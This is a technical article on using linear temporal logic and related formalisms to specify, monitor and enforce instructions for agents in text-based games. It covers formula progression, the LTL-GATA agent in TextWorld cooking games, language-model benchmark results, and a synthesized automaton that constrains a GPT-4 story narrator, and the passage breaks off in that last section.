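# Temporal-logic specifications of instructions and constraints for text-based game agents

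## Text-based games, temporal logic and how a formula is tracked during play

In a text-based game, a player explores and changes a simulated world only by reading written descriptions and typing short commands, such as "open mailbox" or "take leaflet". The genre became popular in the early 1980s with Zork, in which the player starts in a field west of a white house and has to discover what the world contains by entering commands. Researchers now use such games to train and test AI agents because they require reading, memory and planning but no robot or camera.

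Agents in these games often receive instructions in plain language, some about what to achieve and some about what never to do. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for expressing such instructions. It starts from facts that are true or false at each step, such as whether a potato is chopped, and adds operators for how those facts may change over time. Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977 for stating properties of programs, and it is now also used in planning, business process monitoring and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Once an instruction is written as a formula, a small program can update the formula after every move and report whether the agent has violated it so far. Some systems add a shield, a component that stops a bad move before it happens. Because the formula can misstate the instruction and the program can get the state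 of the game wrong, the practical question is how much these tools add to giving the agent the same instruction as plain text.

### A kitchen with a hidden recipe

Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) introduced *TextWorld*, a Python library that generates text-based games automatically. They treat a game as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under incomplete information. The game's state at each turn specifies the position and condition of every room and object. A command moves the game to a new state, with a probability that depends on the old state and the command (in TextWorld the outcome is always certain). The player never sees the state, but receives an observation, a passage of text that usually describes the current room and the result of the last command. The player sometimes also receives a reward. The agent aims to maximise the expected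 sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted.

An observation may not reveal the full state of the game. The reply "taken" might come after taking a blue key or a red apple, and a room description may leave out whether a chest is locked. An agent that looks only at the latest message cannot tell such situations apart.

Games also differ in how the player enters commands. In a parser-based game the player can type anything, but the game recognises only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. In a choice-based game the player picks from a list of the commands permitted at that moment. The cooking games in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games* (Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) are choice-based TextWorld games. The agent has to find ingredients, discover a recipe and process each ingredient as the recipe requires. The easiest games have one room and one ingredient,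 while harder ones spread up to three ingredients across six locations. Cutting an ingredient the wrong way, such as slicing a carrot that should have been diced, ends the game.

Tuli, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games*, describe a small game of this type that serves as a running example. The player stands in a kitchen with a closed fridge, an oven and a stove. A knife lies on the table, and a raw red potato and a cookbook lie on the counter. The opening text contains an instruction to check the cookbook. Doing so earns no points but reveals the recipe, which is to chop the red potato, fry it and prepare the meal. The player earns one point each for taking, chopping and frying the potato, and one each for preparing and eating the meal. The game counts as a success only when the player has eaten the meal. An agent that takes, chops and fries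 the potato and then stops has three of the five points but has still failed, so the score alone is a poor measure of whether an agent followed the instruction.

ScienceWorld is a second text-based environment, built around elementary science. The agent uses written commands to handle objects and tools and carry out multi-step experiments in subjects such as physics, chemistry and biology. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) checks the behaviour of language-model agents against temporal rules, using a ScienceWorld thermometer task alongside the TextWorld kitchen.

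### Propositions, and what decides them

LTL formulas contain propositions, which are named facts such as potato-is-chopped. A trace represents one play as a sequence σ0, σ1, σ2 and so on, where σi is the set of propositions true at step i. An LTL formula can describe a play only in terms of this sequence.

The game supplies text, however, so a labelling function has to convert it into sets of propositions. Alamdari and colleagues define this function as a map from the history of inputs and outputs to the set of propositions that hold as a result. It takes the whole history because the latest message is often not enough, as with "taken".

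There are several ways to label which propositions are true in a game state. TextWorld keeps an exact structured record of the state, so an experimenter with access to it can read off perfect labels. An agent that sees only the text has to estimate them. The agent of Adhikari and colleagues maintains a belief graph, a running estimate of the game state whose nodes are entities and whose links are relations such as "is" or "north of". In one version, the graph holds a number between −1 and 1 for every combination of 10 relation types and 99 entities. In another, it is a list of links that the model takes to be true, which is easy to convert to labels. For example, if the graph links the potato to "chopped", then potato-is-chopped is labelled true. A hand-written parser or a language model can also estimate the labels. Whatever the method, every guarantee about the rest of the system depends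 on the labels being correct.

### The operators

In LTL, every proposition is a formula, and if φ and ψ are formulas, so are NOT φ, φ AND ψ, NEXT φ and φ UNTIL ψ. The remaining operators are abbreviations. OR and IMPLIES have their usual definitions in terms of NOT and AND. EVENTUALLY φ is short for true UNTIL φ, ALWAYS φ is short for NOT EVENTUALLY NOT φ, and φ WEAK UNTIL ψ is short for (φ UNTIL ψ) OR (ALWAYS φ).

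| Formula | True at step i when | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| NEXT cookbook-is-examined | cookbook-is-examined is true at step i+1 | Read the cookbook on your next move. |
| EVENTUALLY meal-is-consumed | meal-is-consumed is true at step i or some later step | Eat the meal at some point. |
| ALWAYS NOT potato-is-sliced | potato-is-sliced is false at step i and at every later step | Never slice the potato. |
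| player-has-knife UNTIL potato-is-chopped | potato-is-chopped is true at some step j, no earlier than i, and player-has-knife is true at every step from i up to but not including j | Chop the potato, and keep hold of the knife until you have. |
| (NOT potato-is-fried) WEAK UNTIL potato-is-chopped | the matching UNTIL formula is true, or potato-is-fried is false at step i and at every later step | Do not fry the potato before it is chopped. |

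A goal requires something to happen at some point, and its simplest form is EVENTUALLY p. A prohibition requires that something never happen, or that it not happen before something else. ALWAYS NOT p expresses the first kind of prohibition. For the second, the right operator is nearly always WEAK UNTIL, although English speakers use "until" for both weak and strong UNTIL.

UNTIL requires the awaited event to occur eventually, while WEAK UNTIL does not. For example, if the rule "do not open the fridge until you have the knife" is written with UNTIL, the player must pick up the knife at some point. In a game whose recipe involves no cutting, a player who cooks a perfect meal without touching the fridge or the knife breaks this rule, but satisfies the WEAK UNTIL version. In the potato game, the two versions of the frying rule give the same result on every winning play because the recipe requires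 chopping anyway, so choosing the wrong operator could go unnoticed in a specification for a long time.

### Finished and unfinished games

Standard LTL semantics uses infinite traces. This suits an operating system, which is supposed to keep running, but a cooking game ends when the player eats the meal, spoils an ingredient, or reaches the move limit. The trace of a finished game is therefore finite, which changes the meaning of some formulas.

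De Giacomo and Vardi set out the finite version in 2013 in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. In this version, EVENTUALLY φ means that φ holds at some step from the current one to the last, and ALWAYS φ means that φ holds at every step in that range. NEXT φ requires a next step, so every NEXT formula is false at the last step, even NEXT true. De Giacomo and Vardi use this to define Last, which marks the end of the trace, as NOT NEXT true.

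Some familiar combinations of operators lose most of their meaning on a finite trace. On an infinite trace, ALWAYS EVENTUALLY fridge-is-closed means that the fridge is closed infinitely often, but on a finite trace it means only that the fridge is closed at the final step. EVENTUALLY ALWAYS fridge-is-closed is a stronger demand on an infinite trace, but the two formulas are equivalent on a finite one. Conditional rules keep more of their meaning. For example, ALWAYS (order-arrives IMPLIES EVENTUALLY order-is-served), which means "whenever an order comes in, serve it at that step or later", is as useful in a finite game as in an endless one.

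During play the situation is different again, since the game has produced only the beginning of a trace and nobody knows the rest. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, proposed three truth values for this case: true, false and inconclusive. In terms of a game:

- The verdict is satisfied if every possible continuation of the trace makes the formula true.
- The verdict is violated if every possible continuation makes it false.
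- Otherwise the verdict is undecided.

A monitor is a program that reports one of these verdicts after each step. During a game, EVENTUALLY meal-is-consumed can become satisfied but never violated, because the player might still eat the meal on a later move. ALWAYS NOT potato-is-sliced can become violated but never satisfied, because the player might still slice the potato. A rule that the potato must be chopped before it is fried can become permanently satisfied, if the player chops it first, or permanently violated, if the player fries it first. When the game ends, the finite-trace meaning decides any formula that is still open, so an unmet EVENTUALLY counts as a failure and an unbroken ALWAYS counts as kept.

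### Rewriting the formula after each move

One way to build a monitor is progression, a technique developed in automated planning. After each step, it rewrites the formula into a residual formula that states only what the rest of the play must satisfy, so the earlier steps can be discarded. Let prog(φ, σ) be the result of progressing φ through a step with true propositions σ. *Decentralised LTL Monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2016) gives nearly all of the rules below; the AND and WEAK UNTIL rules follow from the definitions above.

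```
prog(true, σ)           = true
prog(false, σ)          = false
prog(p, σ)              = true if p is in σ, otherwise false
prog(NOT φ, σ)          = NOT prog(φ, σ)
prog(φ AND ψ, σ)        = prog(φ, σ) AND prog(ψ, σ)
prog(φ OR ψ, σ)         = prog(φ, σ) OR prog(ψ, σ)
prog(NEXT φ, σ)         = φ
prog(EVENTUALLY φ, σ)   = prog(φ, σ) OR EVENTUALLY φ
prog(ALWAYS φ, σ)       = prog(φ, σ) AND ALWAYS φ
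prog(φ UNTIL ψ, σ)      = prog(ψ, σ) OR (prog(φ, σ) AND (φ UNTIL ψ))
prog(φ WEAK UNTIL ψ, σ) = prog(ψ, σ) OR (prog(φ, σ) AND (φ WEAK UNTIL ψ))
```

After each application, the program simplifies the result using standard Boolean rules: true AND φ becomes φ, false AND φ becomes false, true OR φ becomes true, and false OR φ becomes φ. The monitor reports satisfied if the residual is true, violated if it is false, and undecided otherwise.

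Each temporal rule splits an operator into a test on the present step and a copy of the formula for the future. EVENTUALLY p is satisfied if p is true now, and otherwise the whole formula carries over to the next step. ALWAYS p requires p to be true now and also carries over. Bauer and Falcone prove that the split preserves the formula's meaning, in that a trace that begins with σ and continues with w satisfies φ exactly when w satisfies prog(φ, σ).

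The potato recipe shows the rules at work. Tuli and colleagues translate it into five EVENTUALLY clauses joined by AND, one for each scoring event. Their formula leaves the order open, so suppose that the user adds a prohibition of their own, "do not fry the potato before it is chopped". With slightly shortened names, the full specification is:

```
(EVENTUALLY potato-in-player) AND (EVENTUALLY potato-is-chopped)
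AND (EVENTUALLY potato-is-fried) AND (EVENTUALLY meal-in-player)
AND (EVENTUALLY meal-is-consumed)
AND ((NOT potato-is-fried) WEAK UNTIL potato-is-chopped)
```

The player has read the cookbook and is already holding the knife. The first move is to take the potato, which makes potato-in-player true, while the other propositions in the formula are false. The first clause progresses to true OR (EVENTUALLY potato-in-player), which simplifies to true and drops out. Each of the next four clauses progresses to false OR itself, so it stays. Because the potato is neither chopped nor fried, the ordering rule progresses to false OR (NOT false AND the same rule), which simplifies to the rule itself. The formula is updated in the same way after each remaining move.

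| Move | Proposition that becomes true | Residual formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1. take potato | potato-in-player | (EVENTUALLY potato-is-chopped) AND (EVENTUALLY potato-is-fried) AND (EVENTUALLY meal-in-player) AND (EVENTUALLY meal-is-consumed) AND ((NOT potato-is-fried) WEAK UNTIL potato-is-chopped) |
| 2. chop potato | potato-is-chopped | (EVENTUALLY potato-is-fried) AND (EVENTUALLY meal-in-player) AND (EVENTUALLY meal-is-consumed) |
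| 3. fry potato | potato-is-fried | (EVENTUALLY meal-in-player) AND (EVENTUALLY meal-is-consumed) |
| 4. prepare meal | meal-in-player | EVENTUALLY meal-is-consumed |
| 5. eat meal | meal-is-consumed | true (satisfied) |

The second move removes two clauses, the goal of chopping the potato and the ordering rule, because the rule no longer forbids anything once the potato is chopped. A move unrelated to the recipe, such as opening the fridge, would leave the residual unchanged. Removed clauses do not return, whatever happens to the potato later.

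Suppose instead that the player fries the potato on the second move. The goal of frying drops out, as before, but the ordering rule progresses to false OR (NOT true AND the rule). This is false, which makes the whole conjunction false, so the monitor reports a violation at that step. The player can still chop the potato and may earn points for it, but no later moves can correct the order.

### What rewriting misses

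Progression works on the form of a formula, one step at a time, and does not reason about what the formula implies. It can therefore overlook a failure that is already certain. The simplest case is a goal and a prohibition that contradict each other:

```
(EVENTUALLY p) AND (ALWAYS NOT p)
```

No trace satisfies this formula, so by the definition of the three verdicts it is violated before the first move. But if p is false at the first step, the left side progresses to false OR (EVENTUALLY p) and the right side to true AND (ALWAYS NOT p), and simplification returns the original formula. This repeats at every step while p stays false, so the monitor may report undecided for the entire game. It reports the violation only if p becomes true, which makes the right side false. An agent whose recipe requires frying and whose user has banned frying would get no warning that its task is impossible.

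When progression gives a definite verdict, the verdict is correct, but it may report a formula as undecided when the outcome is already settled. *Decentralised LTL monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011), the conference version of the later article, stated a theorem under which an undecided result from progression always meant that the formula really was undecided. The 2016 article keeps only the claim about definite verdicts and gives counterexamples to the claim about undecided ones. One is NEXT NEXT true, which every trace satisfies but which progression detects a step late. Progression can fail to detect a more complex tautology for the whole run.

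How much this matters in practice is debatable. Bauer and Falcone regard such formulas as mostly of theoretical interest and report that they never encountered the problem in experiments with thousands of generated specifications. Alamdari and colleagues repeat that assessment for their own monitor. The assessment is less reassuring when a specification combines clauses from different sources, such as a recipe from the game and prohibitions from a user who has not seen the recipe, because the clauses can then easily contradict each other by accident. A check before play begins can catch these contradictions. Testing whether an LTL formula is satisfiable is PSPACE-complete, so it can be very slow in the worst case, but the formulas for a cooking game are short.

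The main alternative to progression is to compile the formula into an automaton, a finite set of states with a rule for moving between them based on which propositions are true. The monitor then only has to store the automaton's current state. Bauer and colleagues give a construction that yields the smallest possible deterministic monitor and reaches each verdict as early as possible. For the contradictory formula above, such an automaton would start in its violation state. The drawback is that the formula must be compiled before monitoring starts, and the resulting automaton can be far larger than the formula.

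Alamdari and colleagues still chose progression, for three practical reasons. It keeps each rule separate and in its original form, so the monitor can report which rule the agent broke. The user can add or remove rules during a run without recompiling anything. The residual formula is also readable, so a system can put it back into a language model's prompt as a reminder of what is still outstanding. Being able to add rules during a run is particularly useful in the cooking game, because the recipe is unknown until the player opens the cookbook, and its formula then has to be added to the specification.

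Progression can make formulas grow. Alamdari and colleagues give the example EVENTUALLY (pickup AND NEXT EVENTUALLY putdown), which requires picking something up and putting it down later. After a step at which pickup is true, the progression rules produce (EVENTUALLY putdown) OR the whole original formula. This is equivalent to EVENTUALLY putdown, but Boolean simplification alone will not find the equivalence, and such redundant parts can accumulate over a long game. According to Bauer and Falcone, some extra simplification rules normally prevent this.

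Neither method takes the game's rules into account. The possible continuations cover every sequence of truth values, including those the game could never produce. Suppose a cooking game let play continue after a wrong cut, and the player sliced a potato that the recipe said to chop. EVENTUALLY potato-is-chopped could no longer be satisfied, but both a progression monitor and an automaton would still report it as undecided, because nothing in the formula rules out chopping a sliced potato. The person writing the specification can add the missing knowledge by hand as another prohibition. If the formula includes ALWAYS NOT potato-is-sliced, the wrong cut becomes a violation at the step where it happens.

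## Following a recipe written as a formula: the LTL-GATA agent in TextWorld

GATA, the Graph Aided Transformer Agent, was a leading agent for TextWorld's cooking games in 2022. Adhikari and colleagues had introduced this belief-graph agent in 2020, and it learns by reinforcement which of the listed commands to choose. Tuli and colleagues tested whether GATA followed the instructions that appear in the games and found that it mostly did not. They therefore built LTL-GATA, a version whose input includes the instructions as an LTL formula that shrinks as the agent carries them out.

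### An agent that ignored the recipe

Tuli and colleagues trained GATA on sets of 20 and 100 cooking games, at two levels of difficulty, then tested it on 20 new games. It opened the cookbook in at most 3 of those 20 games in every setting, so in the rest it had no information about what the recipe required.

They also trained copies of GATA on games without instructions. They deleted the prompt to check the cookbook, the recipe text, and the hint to pick up a knife that appears when a player tries to cut something without one. These copies scored about as many points and completed about as many games as GATA did with the instructions.

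An agent can do moderately well this way by guessing. In the potato kitchen, taking the potato is worth one point out of five whatever the recipe is. There are three ways to cut it and two appliances to cook it with, and a wrong choice ends the game. If all combinations are equally likely, an agent that guesses and otherwise plays perfectly gets the cut right in a third of games and the whole recipe right in a sixth. On average, it earns about 37% of the points. The GATA models as first published scored almost 40% of the points on games with one cut and one cooking step, but completed almost none of them.

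Forcing GATA to read the recipe did not improve its results. Tuli and colleagues made it examine the cookbook on its first move, which put the recipe into its observations and added links such as "apple needs cut" to its belief graph, but its learned policy did not use this information.

Some of GATA's poor performance came from bugs in its published code. The agent learns to predict, for each command, the total reward it can expect from that point on. The training target should be the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Tuli and colleagues found that the code also added the reward from the next state and did not account for the game ending. Fixing both errors improved GATA considerably, especially in how many games it completed. The experiments on ignored instructions use the repaired agent, so the bugs do not explain those results.

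### From recipe to formula to move

LTL-GATA uses three kinds of instruction:

```
EVENTUALLY player-at-kitchen       (only in games with several rooms)
NEXT cookbook-is-examined
(EVENTUALLY p1) AND (EVENTUALLY p2) AND ... AND (EVENTUALLY pn)
```

The last of these is the recipe, in the form already shown for the potato. It omits unstated steps, such as picking up the knife or opening the fridge, which the agent has to learn for itself. TextWorld prints its recipes in a fixed format, so a small hand-written parser can produce the formulas, although Tuli and colleagues also tried GPT-3 as a translator. The parser runs only on the opening text and the cookbook text. When it produces two instructions at once, the agent works through them in order.

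Each turn then goes as follows:

1. The game returns a passage of text and a list of permitted commands.
2. GATA's graph updater combines the text with the previous belief graph to produce a new one, in the form of a list of links between objects.
3. The belief graph serves as the labelling function. A program called Spot, a standard library for handling LTL, progresses the current formula using the propositions that the graph marks as true.
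4. The policy takes in the text, the graph and the residual formula, and gives every permitted command a score. The agent normally plays the command with the highest score.

The labelling function first needed one repair. Even a labelling function learned from examples can track only the propositions it has been given a way to express, and GATA's training data had no way to record that the player had examined the cookbook. The agent could therefore never have marked that instruction as complete. Tuli and colleagues added the missing link to the data and retrained the graph updater.

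The policy receives the formula as a text string, such as "eventually player_has_pepper and eventually pepper_is_cut". It has no module for logic, so it has to learn the meaning of "eventually" from reward. A small transformer, the type of neural network that language models use, turns the string into a vector of 64 numbers. Separate encoders do the same for the game text, the graph and each command. A two-layer network takes the four vectors and estimates the future reward from choosing that command.

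Tuli and colleagues also changed the reward. If R(s, a) is the game's own reward for taking action a in state s, φ is the current formula and L is the labelling function, then LTL-GATA receives:

```
R_LTL(s, a, φ) = R(s, a) + 1   if prog(φ, L(s, a)) = true
                 R(s, a) − 1   if prog(φ, L(s, a)) = false
                 R(s, a)       otherwise
```

The agent earns one bonus point for each instruction it completes, for a total of up to two in a single-room game and three when it has to find the kitchen first. If it violates an instruction, the episode ends, even if the game would have continued.

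In this study, the penalty and the early ending enforce only one rule, which is that the agent must read the cookbook at the first opportunity. If the agent's next move is anything else, NEXT cookbook-is-examined becomes false and triggers them. An EVENTUALLY clause can never become false while a game is in progress, so neither a recipe nor the kitchen instruction can trigger them.

### Why a policy needs to know what is left

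Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the reward for an action depends only on the current state and the action. A reward for completing an instruction can break that assumption. Take this instruction:

```
(EVENTUALLY fridge-is-open) AND (EVENTUALLY oven-is-open)
```

Suppose one player opens and closes the fridge, while another has not touched it. Both are now in identical kitchens, with the fridge and oven closed. Opening the oven completes the instruction and earns the bonus for the first player, but earns the second player nothing yet. A policy whose only input is the current state of the kitchen must treat both cases alike, so it cannot learn the right behaviour for both.

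The two players have different residual formulas. The first player's is EVENTUALLY oven-is-open, and the second player's is still the whole instruction. More generally, the state, the action and the current formula together determine both the reward and the next formula, prog(φ, L(s, a)). If the policy takes the state and the residual formula as input, the assumption holds again and standard learning methods apply.

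This use of progression predates LTL-GATA. Toro Icarte, Klassen, Valenzano and McIlraith applied it in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent Using LTL* (2018), and Vaezipoor, Li, Toro Icarte and McIlraith developed it in *LTL2Action* (2021). According to Tuli and colleagues, the LTL2Action agent worked in visual environments where it could see the full state and was given correct labels for every proposition. It coped well with instructions much longer than those it was trained on. LTL-GATA extended the approach to a setting where the agent sees only part of the state and has to estimate the labels from text.

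It is less clear how far the argument applies to a cooking game, where a chopped potato stays chopped and the state of the kitchen already records most of what the player has done. An agent with an accurate belief graph and a copy of the recipe could in principle compare the two to work out which steps remain. The fridge example depends on a fact that becomes true and then false again, and the recipe formulas contain few such facts. The residual formula therefore mostly replaced a comparison that the policy could have learned to make. GATA's failure after reading the cookbook suggests that removing the need to learn it still helped a lot.

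### Points earned and meals eaten

For the comparison, Tuli and colleagues reused the games that Adhikari and colleagues had generated. Each level had two training sets, one of 20 games and one of 100, plus 20 games for validation and 20 for testing. In level 0 the agent only has to take an ingredient, prepare the meal and eat it. Level 1 also requires cutting the ingredient, and level 2 requires both cutting and cooking it. Level 3 requires the agent to move between rooms. Tuli and colleagues trained every agent three times with different random seeds, for 100,000 games each time. They tested the version from each run that did best on the validation games and averaged the results. With 20 test games, each game accounts for five percentage points of a run's success rate, so small differences between agents are weak evidence that one is better.

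The recipes in the comparison were short. The longest formula has five clauses, the same number as the potato recipe. Tuli and colleagues left out the original level 4, which has more ingredients, because both agents already struggled with navigation at level 3. They also left out level 5, which mixes the other levels.

With 20 training games, LTL-GATA performed consistently well on the single-room levels, while the other agents' performance dropped sharply at level 2. With 100 training games, LTL-GATA improved considerably. Tuli and colleagues attribute the improvement to the greater number of foods and preparations in the larger training set, since each one adds new propositions that the text encoder has to interpret.

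Level 2 also has the largest gap between points earned and games completed. Averaged over the two training sets, the percentage of games the repaired GATA completed there was about 60% as high as the percentage of available points it earned, compared with about 82% for LTL-GATA. Adhikari and colleagues had reported only points, so their results did not show this gap.

LTL-GATA lost most of its advantage at level 3, and both agents often failed even to reach the kitchen. The instruction EVENTUALLY player-at-kitchen specifies the destination but not the route. It also stays unchanged until the agent arrives, so it provides no feedback on whether the agent is getting closer. Tuli and colleagues suggest that LTL could record which rooms the agent has visited or store directions it has learned, but they did not try either.

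### Which parts made the difference

In a follow-up experiment, Tuli and colleagues switched off progression, so the agent saw the original formula throughout. It performed worse than the agents with no formula at all. They conclude that the unchanged formula confused the agent considerably, because it still lists chopping the potato after the agent has chopped it. Lost bonuses may also have contributed. The bonus depends on the formula progressing to true, and a recipe that is never updated can do so only if all its propositions are true at the same step. The agent would therefore have lost most of its bonuses if the rewards also came from the unchanged formula, which Tuli and colleagues do not specify.

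They then tested the reward and the early ending separately, at level 1 with both training sets and at level 2 with 20 training games. Either one was enough for LTL-GATA. With neither, which they tried only at level 2, the agent stopped opening the cookbook, so it never received a recipe formula and its performance fell back to GATA's. This fits the view that the reward and the early ending matter because they get the agent to read the cookbook, which earns no points in itself.

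LTL-GATA also differs from GATA in its architecture. It has a separate text encoder for each kind of input, which Tuli and colleagues found worked better than a shared one, and it combines the encoded inputs in a simpler way. If these changes had produced the improvement, the version without incentives should have kept some of it. Instead it did about as well as GATA, so the recipe formula seems to be the cause, at least on the one level and training set where they ran this test.

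The last experiment varied the wording of the formula. LTL-GATA normally treats a proposition such as pepper_is_cut as one word, whose vector is the average of the vectors for "pepper", "is" and "cut". Tuli and colleagues hoped that splitting propositions into ordinary words would help an agent trained on only 20 games handle unfamiliar foods. The agent performed almost the same when its instruction read "eventually player has pepper and eventually pepper is cut", which is close to plain English.

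### Would a checklist have done as well?

Tuli and colleagues conclude that their results show the benefits of a formal representation of instructions. The recipe formulas, however, are lists of goals in no particular order, with no prohibitions. For a formula of this kind, progression only crosses off completed clauses. The following program, which uses no logic, produces the same list of outstanding items after every move:

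```
remaining = [potato-in-player, potato-is-chopped, potato-is-fried,
             meal-in-player, meal-is-consumed]
after each move: delete every item that the belief graph marks as true
```

The policy's input would then be "player has potato, potato is chopped" instead of "eventually player has potato and eventually potato is chopped". Because "eventually" and "and" appear in the same places in every recipe formula, they do not help the policy distinguish recipes. The instruction to read the cookbook uses a different operator, but a single line of code could enforce that instruction too.

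None of the agents in the study had such a checklist:

| Agent | What it has of the recipe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GATA | The recipe text, if it opens the cookbook, which it rarely does | Much the same as with all instructions deleted |
| GATA, forced to read | The recipe text once, plus "needs" links in the belief graph | No improvement |
| LTL-GATA without progression | The full formula at every step | Worse than the agents with no formula |
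| LTL-GATA | The remaining part of the formula at every step | Best on every level |
| GATA with a plain-text checklist | The remaining items at every step | Not tested |

The comparisons support the narrower conclusion that this kind of agent benefits greatly from an explicit, current list of what it still has to do. Reading the recipe once is not enough, and a list that is never updated is worse than no list. None of the experiments separates the effect of the list from the effect of writing it in LTL. A plain checklist would very probably have worked as well, since the LTL formulas used here differ little from one.

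One argument for LTL is that it handles many kinds of instruction with one mechanism. The checklist program would need new code for "do not fry the potato before it is chopped", whereas a progression program already handles it. Tuli and colleagues similarly describe the temporal operators as independent of the domain, with GATA supplying the kitchen vocabulary. LTL-GATA also took about as long to train as the repaired GATA, roughly 24 hours on 20 games. But their experiments never tested LTL's generality. An ordering rule or a prohibition would have tested it, because a checklist cannot express either one.

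### Language models in the same kitchens

GATA and LTL-GATA are small networks that start with word vectors and learn everything else from playing. Language models can now play the same kind of game with no training on it and no formula. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 of them on 122 text games, including ten TextWorld cooking games. The easiest cooking game has one ingredient in one room and takes 7 moves, and the hardest has three ingredients in 12 locations and takes 44. Each model was briefly told to finish with the highest score. It had a limit of 100 moves and had to type its commands instead of choosing from a list.

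Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every point on all ten games, though in a single run. OpenAI's o1 averaged 97.8% of the points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 97.3%, and both lost points only on the hardest game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 95.5%, but it got only six of the eleven points on the hardest game, so it never ate that game's meal. GPT-4o averaged 83.6%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.7%.

On Microsoft's leaderboard for the suite, o3 also has a perfect TextWorld score at two of its three reasoning settings. The newest models listed there date from spring 2025, and by then the cooking games no longer distinguished the best ones. The suite's 54 games written for human players were much harder, and the same o3 runs earned about 16% of the points on them. On a different set of classic adventures, *TextQuests* (2025) measured GPT-5's progress at 37.8% without clues and 71.2% with them.

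The suite also includes a version of Simon Says that is directly relevant to the progression experiment. The player sees a list of up to 100 commands at the start and has to carry them out in order, and any mistake restarts the game. Cui and colleagues report that nine of the 34 models did well on the hardest version. Completed commands were not crossed off, so the models had to track their position using the original list and the transcript of the game so far. LTL-GATA, by contrast, did worse than an agent with no list when its list of at most five items was not updated.

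Navigation, LTL-GATA's weak point, still slows language models down. In *Beyond Manuals and Tasks*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 25 cooking games with up to 12 rooms and counted only completed meals. An agent built on GPT-4.1 that reasons in writing before each move completed 33% of the games within 50 moves, 81% within 100 and 93% with no limit. The same agent built on DeepSeek-V3 completed at most 37%. Cai and colleagues then had a separate program explore each game in advance and record what it found, such as where objects were and what the recipe required. With this document, GPT-4.1 completed 83% of the games within 50 moves and all of them within 100, and DeepSeek-V3 reached 95%. The document was plain text and listed facts about the house that an instruction to reach the kitchen does not include.

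Results from 2026 vary widely with the model and how it was prepared. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026), the model Jev completed all ten of the easiest cooking games, five of ten games with two ingredients in six rooms, and none of ten with three ingredients in nine rooms. Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, completed two, three and none of the games in these same sets. Shen and Li (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient State Representations*, trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to imitate ideal play, and it won 97.8% of 45 three-ingredient games in 6 to 12 rooms. It chose from a list of permitted commands, as GATA does, but unlike GATA it could see the full history of the game.

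Shen and Li then removed the history, in something close to the missing checklist experiment. At each step the model saw only the current observation and a short written note. When a program wrote the note from the game's true facts, about 47 tokens (roughly 35 words) were enough for the model to win 98% to 100% of the games. When a language model wrote the note and revised it after every move, the success rate never exceeded 17%, even with up to 128 tokens, because the model that wrote the note kept dropping facts before they were needed.

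The accurate note was ordinary text with no temporal operators. It was also based on the game's true state, whereas LTL-GATA had to rely on an estimate. A program updates both the note and the formula by fixed rules, so facts don't get lost through careless rewriting. Instructing the language model to always keep certain facts, such as the locations of food and tools, helped only in part. With that rule and twice the space, the model won 40% of games when it could start cooking right after reading the recipe, and 22% when it first had to wander through the house for 40 moves.

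## Keeping an interactive story within its rules: an automaton that steers the narrator

A language model can also run a text-based game instead of playing it. It writes a passage of a story, offers the player some choices, and continues from the one the player picks. Unlike TextWorld, it has no exact record of the game's state, so it can put the player in a cave on the first page even when the author's instructions forbid that.

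*Enforcing Temporal Constraints on Generative Agent Behavior with Reactive Synthesis* (Rothkopf, Zeng and Santolucito, 2024) presents a choose-your-own-adventure game in which a small automaton directs the narrator, GPT-4. The game's author writes temporal rules, and a synthesis program turns them into the automaton before play begins. At each turn, the automaton determines what kind of passage GPT-4 should write next.

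### A logic for programs that call a language model

The rules are written in Temporal Stream Logic (TSL), which *Temporal Stream Logic* (Finkbeiner, Klein et al., 2017) introduced for building apps and controllers. TSL keeps the operators of LTL but replaces simple propositions with two kinds of statement about data. A predicate applies a yes-or-no test, as in inCave(summary). An update stores the result of a function, as in [passage ← toCave(summary)], which means the next passage is whatever toCave returns for the current story summary. The program can read a stored value at the next step, so it can keep a counter, for example.

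In the story system, the predicates and most of the functions are calls to GPT-4. The function toCave prompts GPT-4 to write a passage in which the reader encounters a cave. The predicate inCave prompts it to check whether the main character is actively in a cave and return 0 or 1.

Reactive synthesis goes further than monitoring and constructs a program whose outputs make the formula true whatever inputs arrive. If no such program exists, the synthesis tool reports that the specification is unrealisable. In TSL, the program must also work for every implementation of the functions and predicates. This suits functions that a language model implements, such as toCave, because nobody can state exactly what they will return.

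The price is that TSL synthesis is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can settle every specification. Finkbeiner's team begin by treating each predicate and update as an ordinary LTL proposition and passing the result to an LTL solver. This loses the fact that the same test on the same data always gives the same answer. Suppose a program receives a value x that will eventually pass a test p, and it must end up storing a value y that passes p. It can simply copy x into y when x passes, but to the LTL solver p(x) and p(y) are unrelated. The tool detects the problem, adds the missing fact and tries again:

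```
ALWAYS ([y ← x] IMPLIES (p(x) IFF NEXT p(y)))
```

Most of the specifications Finkbeiner and colleagues tried, including a music player and a driving controller, took seconds. One that needed nine such repairs took about half an hour, and another did not finish within 10,000 seconds. The same-answer requirement also applies to GPT-4, so in theory the story system needs a fixed random seed to make the model's replies repeatable.

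### No cave before a market

With two locations, a specification for the story looks like this:

```
Assumptions about the language model
  (NOT inCave) AND (NOT inMarket)              [at the first step]
  ALWAYS ([passage ← toCave] IFF NEXT inCave)
  ALWAYS ([passage ← toMarket] IMPLIES EVENTUALLY inMarket)

Guarantees about the story
  (NOT inCave) WEAK UNTIL inMarket
  ALWAYS EVENTUALLY inCave
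  ALWAYS EVENTUALLY inMarket
```

The first guarantee is the ordering rule, which has the same form as the rule about chopping before frying. The other two require the story to keep returning to both places, which makes sense because TSL, like standard LTL, uses infinite traces.

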